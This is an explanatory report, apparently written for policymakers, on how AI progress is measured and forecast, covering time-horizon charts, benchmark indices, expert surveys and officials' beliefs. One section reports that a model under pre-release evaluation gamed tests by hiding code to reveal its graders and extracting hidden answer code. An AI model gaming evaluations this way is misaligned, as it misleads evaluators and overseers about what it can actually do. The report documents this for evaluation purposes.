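H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

The table shows how much depends on d. The last column treats a working week as 40 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Doubling time | One-hour horizon after one year | One-hour horizon after two years | Time to go from a week to a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | 11 hours | 40 months |
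| 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours | 23 months |
| 3.6 months | 10 hours | 102 hours | 20 months |

A minister who hears that "the length of tasks AI can do is growing exponentially" could take it to mean any of these rows. It helps to ask what the doubling time is, and which years and tasks it comes from. The doubling time matters more than the starting point, because an error in it grows with every year of extrapolation. If today's horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR's estimate, a trend with a 3.6-month doubling time reaches every later milestone only about four months late. Whether the trend continues depends on the computing power, algorithms and automated research behind it, so the formula alone is no reason to expect that it will.

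Anyone using the horizon to make a decision also has to choose a success rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, advises governments to fix in advance the events that would make them revisit their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. Suppose a government sets the trigger at two weeks and uses METR's chart to judge it. At 50% success, models that can do a week-long task are one doubling from the trigger, or about four months. If the 80% horizon is still eight times shorter, as it was in May, it needs three more doublings, which takes another 11 months. Two officials who agree on the trigger and the data could therefore expect it to be met almost a year apart because they chose different success rates.

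### Merging many benchmarks into one scale

METR's tasks cover a narrow range of work, and other benchmarks cover other kinds. But most benchmarks are informative only briefly, because they can't distinguish between models that all score zero or all score 100%. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by using the scores of models tested on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical framework. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of *a* × (*C* − *D*), and the framework uses the values that best fit all the known scores.

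Suppose model X scores 50% on an easy test and model Y scores 88%. With a slope of 1, this puts Y two units above X. On a harder test, Y scores 12% and model Z scores 50%, so Z is two units above Y. Z is therefore four units above X, even if X never took the hard test and Z never took the easy one (where its expected score is about 98%).

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index, up from the previous high of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equals a little over four months of progress at that rate. The new record was above the trend. Epoch AI later found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it, which makes it less likely that the jump was specific to one company.

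Nobody can say directly how much better a model with 174 points is than one with 169. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every measure of AI capability has this problem, because none has units like degrees Celsius, where each degree is the same increase in temperature. Whether progress looks exponential therefore depends partly on the scale. The same few years of progress appear as a fairly steady climb on Epoch AI's index and as repeated doubling on METR's chart. If one adviser tells a committee that progress is linear and another says it is exponential, both may be describing the same models accurately.

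A change of speed on a single scale is more informative. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the 2024 acceleration in Epoch AI's index also appears in other measures. The acceleration seems to coincide with the release of the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. But the measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

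### Freelance projects, cyber tasks and cost

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to ordinary paid work. It gives AI agents real projects that freelancers were paid to do and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When the test was introduced in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at a high effort setting, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%.

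The score rose sixteenfold in 13 months, which is impressive on a test that people once cited as evidence of how little AI could do. It can't keep rising at that rate, because it is already 41% and can at most grow by another factor of 2.4. The remaining projects are also presumably harder. A client who commissions freelance work would still find most of the results worse than a professional's, but might be happy with 41% if they could look at a result before paying.

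Security officials are more specifically concerned with the length of hacking task that a model can do alone. AISI estimated in December 2025 that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, one hour becomes eight after two years. The estimate predates the strongest models of 2026, and AISI used different tasks from METR, so the difference between their figures does not show that cyber skills are lagging.

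Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has also been falling, by about 13-fold a year. At that rate, something that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years. In Epoch AI's example, the cost fell faster than average. In the less than 18 months after January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate.

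Officials can easily misjudge how this affects access. If only a few well-funded groups can afford a dangerous capability this year, many more may be able to afford it next year. But spending on the newest models has been rising, because people give them far more work. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used agents for work that would cost $2,400 a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

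### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, involve no colleagues, and assume no background knowledge. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

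Until recently, outsiders could only guess how large this difference was. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported success rates for work that the company's researchers had delegated to agents. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. So the 50% horizon on real research work at OpenAI was probably about two or three hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's chart was about a working week, more than ten times as long.

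The gap is even wider at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated 80% horizons from figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use. As Faisal reports, these were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam's projections from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than such projections imply.

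There are reasons to discount the exact ratios. METR had not measured the horizons attributed to it, which Naam inferred from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a task that takes them an hour may take several hours for the newcomers whose pace METR uses. Some of Naam's critics add that researchers sometimes delegate tasks that nobody could complete, which severely lowers an 80% horizon. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if one in four is impossible, it cannot reach 80% at all. These factors probably account for a good part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of a 33-fold difference.

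The same data show quick improvement on real work. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the tasks were comparable, the length of task that agents could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. However, the mix of tasks changed over that period, and the improvement may only reflect researchers learning which jobs to give an agent.

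A single average for "research tasks" conceals large differences in AI agents' results across types of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

In its November update, METR also tried to test judgment. In one task, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to use. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it had rated models "clearly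 below the bar". There are not yet enough tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI tried six newer models on its own staff's work. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's index.

National statistics show even less of the growth that benchmarks record. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years. This is consistent with the benchmarks, because large gains in a small part of the economy barely change the national figure. If AI doubled the output of workers who produce 1% of the economy's output, national productivity would rise by only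 1%, and ordinary fluctuations could hide that. Productivity figures are therefore a poor early warning of what AI can do, though they are useful for checking claims that it has already transformed the economy, and the current figures are good evidence against such claims.

Measures of activity lie between the two and are easy to overinterpret. The Rundown AI reports that the time OpenAI's agents spend running has risen elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. That total counts running time whether or not the agents produce anything useful. In September, OpenAI cautioned in an earlier *Research acceleration* post (2026) that the overall pace of progress would probably not increase as much as such figures.

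### Easy questions and consistent answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from a group at Google, tests models on 544 questions that people find easy, whereas most benchmarks test the hardest things a model can do. The group built these questions from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question.

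Nearly three-quarters of the mistakes involved visual perception, and letting a model reason for longer helped much less with these than with mistakes on text. The weakness may therefore be fairly specific to images, and an office that handles only text could see far fewer errors than one that handles scanned forms or charts.

These results matter more than another record on a difficult test to somebody deciding whether to let a model act unsupervised. A model that can prove a hard theorem may still misread a simple diagram, which most people would not expect of a human expert. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do and hide the simple tasks it still fails. METR's chart partly does the same, since it usually shows the task length at which models succeed 50% of the time. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very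 short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result.

### Cheating and unreleased models

A benchmark overstates ability when a model scores without doing the work. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. The longest tasks seem especially vulnerable. Metavert reports that in METR's May review, at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks over eight hours were illegitimate.

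Public measurements also lag behind what companies have. In the same May report, METR judged that the best internal models probably had 50% horizons of 16 hours or more and 80% horizons of three to four hours, compared with 12 hours and 1.5 hours for public models. If horizons double every four months, the gap in 80% horizons amounts to a lead of at least four months. METR also doesn't test every public model, and its checks on a new one usually take a week or two, sometimes more. The longest horizon an official can find on METR's page is therefore a lower bound on the frontier, but it overestimates practical ability because the test tasks are cleaner than real work.

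### Why one chart travels so well

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) called METR's graph "the most famous chart in AI". The chart's units probably explain much of its fame. A legislator doesn't know what a score of 174 means but knows what a person can do in an hour or a week. The chart also shows change over time with a single rising line, and a doubling time is easy to remember and repeat.

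This simplicity can mislead readers. On the usual version of the chart, each step up the vertical axis multiplies the task length, so steady doubling appears as a straight line, and readers who miss this may think the growth is gradual. On an ordinary axis, the same data look almost flat for years and then climb steeply, which can suggest a sudden break even though METR found a fairly regular trend. The points also look more precise than they are. For Opus 4.6, the ends of the confidence interval are more than three doublings apart, or roughly a year of progress.

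METR's result means that an agent succeeds about half the time on well-specified technical tasks that take a week, and someone still has to check which attempts succeeded. The headline "AI can do a week's work" omits these limits, so someone who has read only that might expect to hand a model a week of a civil servant's job.

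## Forecasts, and what decision-makers need beyond a forecast

METR's chart shows how fast one kind of AI ability is growing, but not when AI will match people at most work. Officials who want a date usually turn to forecasts, where they can find dates from 2030 to 2116. Much of that range comes from differences in who made the forecast and exactly what they were predicting.

### What a panel of experts expected in 2026

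The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

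Headlines tend to drop the assumption. Multiplying by 80% gives the experts a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

The definition was also demanding. The system had to be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. More than half of the panel also had to agree that such a system existed. A model that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but not psychotherapists wouldn't count. Neither would a model that a company kept for its own research, though this case matters most to the argument about automated AI research.

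The same panel expects large effects sooner than these dates suggest. For 2040, experts gave an average chance of 24% that AI would be about as important as agriculture, and 11% that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance of something at least as important as agriculture, compared with roughly 20% for AGI a year earlier. The comparison is loose because it mixes averages and medians, but many experts evidently think AI could transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI, so an official who waits for AGI before acting could be very late.

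### How AI researchers changed their minds

The best-known older forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 responses of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

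The date by which researchers gave this a 50% chance barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but in 2023 it dropped to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in between, and they probably explain much of the change, though the survey couldn't establish that. These results are now dated, since the researchers answered before reasoning models and capable agents existed. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, and it took three. But they also expected AI to take 19 years to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 still couldn't produce one.

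### How the question changes the answer

Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

One possible explanation is that the second group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem more distant. Some may also have been thinking of when employers would actually replace people, although both questions told them to consider only feasibility. It is an easy mistake to make. Sarma and colleagues, in RAND's April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, describe the 2116 figure as requiring economic deployment, which the question explicitly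 excluded. (Language models did most of the drafting of that review, and researchers checked and revised it.)

The form of the question also affects the forecast. Half of the researchers gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally. This effect can't explain the whole shift since 2022, because even 34 years is less than the combined estimate of 37 a year earlier.

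An early version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gave 23% as experts' estimate of the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The pseudonymous critic titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that panellists had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of events. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a fifth of their colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the main findings were unaffected. It had chosen the question because it could later score the answers, which is hard to do for a vague event such as rapid progress.

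A precise rule has its own drawbacks. The panel was asked to estimate the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030 because the question counts a problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication to do so. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as Scientific American reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Mayland's 2% will still almost certainly look right when the 2027 question closes. The institute took seven years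 to recognise the only earlier solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, so even the 2030 question could resolve as "no".

So although "2% by 2027" was a good forecast, it would have badly misled an official who took it as a forecast of what AI would be able to do.

### How forecasters have done so far

The most useful test began in 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

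Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply cautious about new technology. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that simply extended existing trends. An official looking a year or two ahead might therefore do as well by extending a measured trend as by relying on one expert's opinion.

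Newer forecasts may have the same weakness. In spring 2026, the LEAP experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight requires about 1.2 doublings. That would take about five months if the horizon doubles every four months, and under nine months at the older rate of every seven months. The experts either expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 or hadn't done this calculation.

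Respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025 did better, though they were a much less representative group, since they had chosen to take part and many worked in or around AI safety. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. They underestimated AI companies' revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which also reports 2030 as their median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task.

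Their date for AGI may deserve more trust than LEAP's, but there is little evidence for that. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it didn't show whose views on those risks to trust. It may not help in choosing between dates for AGI either.

### Weaknesses that more forecasts won't fix

AGI has not arrived, so nobody can have a track record of predicting it. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. The same literature suggests that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they make the prediction. The researchers' median in 2023 and the LEAP experts' median in 2026 fit this pattern, at 24 years ahead each, but the researchers' median in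 2016 was outside that range, at 45 years ahead.

Models based on computing power look more rigorous but have similar problems. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, the best known, compared the computing power available for AI with estimates of what the human brain uses. Those estimates differ by factors of thousands or more, and modest changes to them can move the forecast by decades. Few other teams have tried to reproduce such models or build competing ones.

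Sarma and colleagues put little weight on specific dates, but they regard the general shift towards earlier dates as a strong signal. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasts from surveys and computing models also moved earlier. But Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. If people who build models read the surveys, and people who answer surveys read about the models, agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it appears.

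Average forecasts can also change because different people are answering. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* therefore tracks individual forecasters, some of whom have changed direction more than once. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his AGI dates later during 2025, then moved them earlier again in 2026.

A more basic objection is that AGI may not be a useful thing to predict. AI abilities are very uneven, so a system that outperforms people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what remains. Sarma and colleagues accept much of this but think particular abilities are still worth forecasting.

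### What a forecast leaves out

Mayland's 2% depended more on the rules of a mathematics prize than on anything about AI. So a person can forecast accurately without understanding much of the situation. An official may also know a great deal about AI without having a date for AGI in mind.

A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a certain date. Situational understanding also covers what AI can do at present, what is driving its progress, what this means for one's own job, and which signs should change one's mind. For the head of a national cybersecurity agency, these might be:

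- **Present state:** which steps of an attack models can already carry out alone, and how much that costs.
- **Causes:** whether attackers need a new model, or only lower prices for a model that already exists.
- **Consequences:** which hospitals and utilities run systems that would take years to replace.
- **Signs:** a test result that would justify moving money before the next budget.

Decision-makers can plan without knowing whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050. Dangerous abilities could appear well before AGI, however it is defined, so Sarma and colleagues advise security officials to respond when a model first shows such an ability, rather than wait until the ability is widely used. A labour ministry can respond more to observed changes in jobs and wages, but it has to start some work before those changes appear, because retraining programmes and new benefits take years to legislate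 and set up.

Forecasting can help officials identify which signs to watch for. A pilot study in METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow from certain test results. For example, it asked how likely the pace of AI progress was to more than triple if AI matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027. Eighteen people are too few to put much weight on the exact answers, but the format is still useful to officials because it connects a result they may see to a consequence they care about, while most forecasts give only a date.

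Sarma and colleagues caution against making such signs automatic triggers. AI has passed professional exams and many other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but no single one caused a dramatic change in policy. Officials argue about what each result means, and the right response depends on circumstances they can't fully foresee. So if governments choose these events in advance, as the RAND review recommends, each event should prompt officials to decide on a response, not commit them to one.

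### A 10% chance in three years

Suppose an official believes there is a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, and that preparing for it takes four. If the chance is the same every year, the probability that it arrives within t years is

P(t) = 1 − 0.9^(t/3)

The forecast probability reaches 50% after nearly 20 years. An official who looks only at that median date might wait 15 years to start preparing, so that everything is ready exactly then, but this would leave a 50% chance of being too late. The chance is 27% if preparation starts in five years and 13% if it starts today. So the official also needs some measures that take weeks or months, such as an emergency plan and contacts at the AI companies.

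A colleague could have the same median date but be confident that nothing would happen for ten years, and so could safely wait six years before starting. The difference in what to do comes entirely from their forecasts for the early years.

The right choice also depends on what preparation costs and how much damage it would prevent. At first, each year of delay adds about three percentage points to the chance of being too late. If preparation costs €100 million and would prevent €10 billion in damage, a year's delay adds about €300 million in expected losses, far more than the official could save by postponing the spending. If it would prevent only €100 million in damage, a year's delay adds about €3 million, and waiting to learn more may be sensible.

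The 2023 survey of researchers produced a median date and an early risk as far apart as the official's. Its combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047 but a 10% chance by 2027. A combined figure can hide disagreement. If one person in ten is certain of an event and the other nine rule it out, the average is also 10%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. An official who sees 10% should ask whether it reflects disagreement or individual uncertainty, because disagreement can sometimes be settled by finding out what the minority knows.

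Sceptics make a good objection to the whole calculation: multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss can justify almost any spending, and the probability is the number people know least about. Someone who puts the three-year chance at 0.1% would calculate that a year's delay costs about €3 million rather than €300 million. Sarma and colleagues add that early action can do harm that is easy to overlook. Badly designed rules may favour large companies over small ones, block defensive uses of AI, or keep researchers from pursuing inventions, a loss that nobody can count.

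### Three lists of what decision-makers should know

Several people and organisations have proposed what decision-makers should understand. In mid-2026, the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials about AI risk, listed five beliefs. Each combines something an official can check with a judgement that remains open.

| Proposed belief | What an official can check | What remains a judgement |
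|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is a real possibility, and companies are racing to build it | Companies' stated goals and spending | Whether their methods can achieve it |
| It could be only a few years away | What developers and forecasters predict | Whether they are right |
| Companies can't reliably control such a system, and don't claim to | Whether any company says it has solved the problem | How hard the problem will prove |
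| AI that improves itself would speed everything up, including the risks | How much AI speeds up research now | Whether each gain leads to another |
| Nobody else is handling the problem, which could kill a large share of humanity | Who is working on it, and with what money and powers | How likely the catastrophe is |

The claim about control includes the fact that is easiest to check, which is whether a company says it has solved the problem. The claim that nobody else is handling the problem is overstated, because AISI and METR both test frontier models, though neither can stop a company from training one.

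Forecasters disagree most about the chance of catastrophe. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, though 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. A briefer can accurately tell a minister that many specialists take the danger seriously, but not that they agree on how large it is.

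The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) recommends "no-regrets" actions, which should improve preparedness even if policymakers are unsure when or how advanced AI will arrive. The options include more government capacity to test models, planning exercises, channels for AI companies to report incidents, and closer work with allies. The report also proposes a central office for AI risk, partly modelled on the US National Counterterrorism Center. It follows a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025.

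An official can support much of this without accepting any of CeSIA's judgements, though most of the list would be more fairly called "low-regrets" than "no-regrets". People who can test AI models would be useful even if progress stopped, because governments already use and regulate the technology. The central office is harder to call "no-regrets", because it would take money and authority from other agencies, and governments rarely close such offices when the danger turns out to be smaller than expected.

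*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) starts from one government's responsibilities. (RAND Europe published the paper in December 2025, and a version reposted in May 2026 has the same content.) It treats AGI as plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and judges Europe's preparedness by how well its institutions follow frontier AI, how strong its position in the industry is, and whether its policies are coherent and properly funded. Much of the assessment is factual, such as the findings that Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its developers are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

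They ask the President of the European Commission to commission a report, rather than recommending specific measures themselves. The report would address three questions: how Europe can gain economically from AGI without losing its independence, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can help keep the world stable. These questions are closer to the decisions a European official has to make than a date for AGI or a probability of extinction.

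### Whether the lists assume their conclusion

A sceptic could object that all three lists are designed to lead to the same conclusion, that urgent action is needed. An official who accepted all five of CeSIA's beliefs could hardly oppose such action, and none of the five would make anyone less worried. The list doesn't mention that new technologies have often taken decades to change the economy, or that regulation can do harm. If being informed means accepting the list, an official who has heard the arguments and rejected them counts as uninformed.

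The same objection applies less strongly to the other two. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, was a partner in the Washington meeting and funded the report. The report records that some people consider AGI too incoherent or too distant to deserve policymakers' sustained attention, but all its options involve more preparation. Negele and colleagues examine the evidence on timing before they ask how to prepare, and they discuss the view that AI investment is a bubble. They note that a bubble could burst without preventing AGI, much as the internet went on to change society after the dot-com crash. Yet a commission that had to report on how Europe should prepare for AGI would be unlikely to conclude that preparation was unnecessary.

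Advocates can reply that leaving catastrophe off a list also assumes a conclusion, since an official who never hears of the possibility will treat its probability as zero. That is a good reason to include the arguments that catastrophe could happen, but not to present their conclusion as something every informed person knows. A fairer list would also include evidence that its author finds inconvenient. Someone worried about rapid progress would include the weak productivity figures and agents' failures at open-ended research, and someone who expects slow change would include the forecasts that AI progress has already exceeded.

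## Surveys of beliefs and counts of what lawmakers say

Asking decision-makers is the most direct way to find out whether they hold beliefs like those on CeSIA's list. Pollsters have surveyed the staff of one AI company, local officials in the United States, and the general public in several countries. Surveys of more senior politicians are much harder to find. When Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) published *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, they knew of only one earlier survey of US policymakers' opinions on AI, and it also covered local officials. Most of the evidence about Congress therefore comes from counts of its members' public statements.

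### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and the US public mostly the same questions. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, *The AI expectations gap*, 2026).

The staff figures come from an internal poll that 1,334 people answered. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. 박정환's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, explains the wording. Respondents saw eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and predicted when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. They were asked only what would be technically possible, not whether anyone would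 use AI for the task.

The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do (perception, in Endsley's terms) but very different views of how fast it would improve (projection). Telling people more about current models might therefore do little to close the gap.

| Measure | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
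| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% (those with jobs) | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median respondent's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

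Sacher and colleagues used an economic model to calculate the economic growth implied by each respondent's answers, rather than asking respondents to predict growth themselves. Even the public's 5.4% is roughly twice the usual US rate, so many of the people whose answers produced it might reject it if they saw it.

The 39% also excludes people who answered "don't know", who made up 12% to 21% of the public sample, depending on the question. The share of all adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery was therefore probably between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

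Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, and the share rose from 39% to 44%. The change is probably too large to be sampling noise. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem between the two rounds, which may have persuaded some people, but the survey can't show whether it did.

People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. According to 박정환, Sacher and colleagues infer that staff and the public differ because of their experience of what AI can do, not because they hold different theories of the labour market. This is plausible, since Anthropic's staff build and use frontier models every day. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and employees who own shares in one have a reason to hope that progress is rapid.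 A single survey can't separate these explanations.

Most of the 1,334 staff don't decide when Anthropic releases a model or what it tells governments, and according to the study, their answers are not the company's plans or official forecasts. But the results show what an Anthropic executive probably hears from colleagues. When nine in ten of them expect Nobel-level AI by 2030, the executive may find it hard to remember that most voters don't expect it by then.

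### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz and colleagues used the nonprofit CivicPulse to survey random samples of elected officials in US counties, municipalities and townships. CivicPulse collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds.

The share of officials who agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56% to 74%. Most of the increase came from Republicans, whose support went from 43% to 68%, while Democrats' support went from 75% to 84%. Officials also became more pessimistic about the overall effect of AI up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected it to be positive and 35% negative. A year later, 22% expected it to be positive and 55% negative.

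CivicPulse drew a new sample each time, so the survey can't show which individuals changed their minds. Support for regulation rose 18 points, far more than the sampling error of four or five points for groups of this size. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, though Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences in the same year.

Just over half of the officials said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and only about 30% said they would. Most also thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

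The survey is weak evidence of what officials understood about the pace of AI progress, because its main questions were about AI's effects on society between 2025 and 2050 and how governments should respond. For example, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, but an official could expect that and still believe AI would never get much better than it was in 2023, since face-recognition cameras already existed. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the officials answered before reasoning models and capable agents existed. None of them held state or national office.

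### How wording affects what the public seems to expect

Legislators who have no settled view of AI may follow voters' views, but what voters appear to think depends heavily on the question asked. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports on a 2024 survey that invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults, of whom 1,026 took part. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, estimated when.

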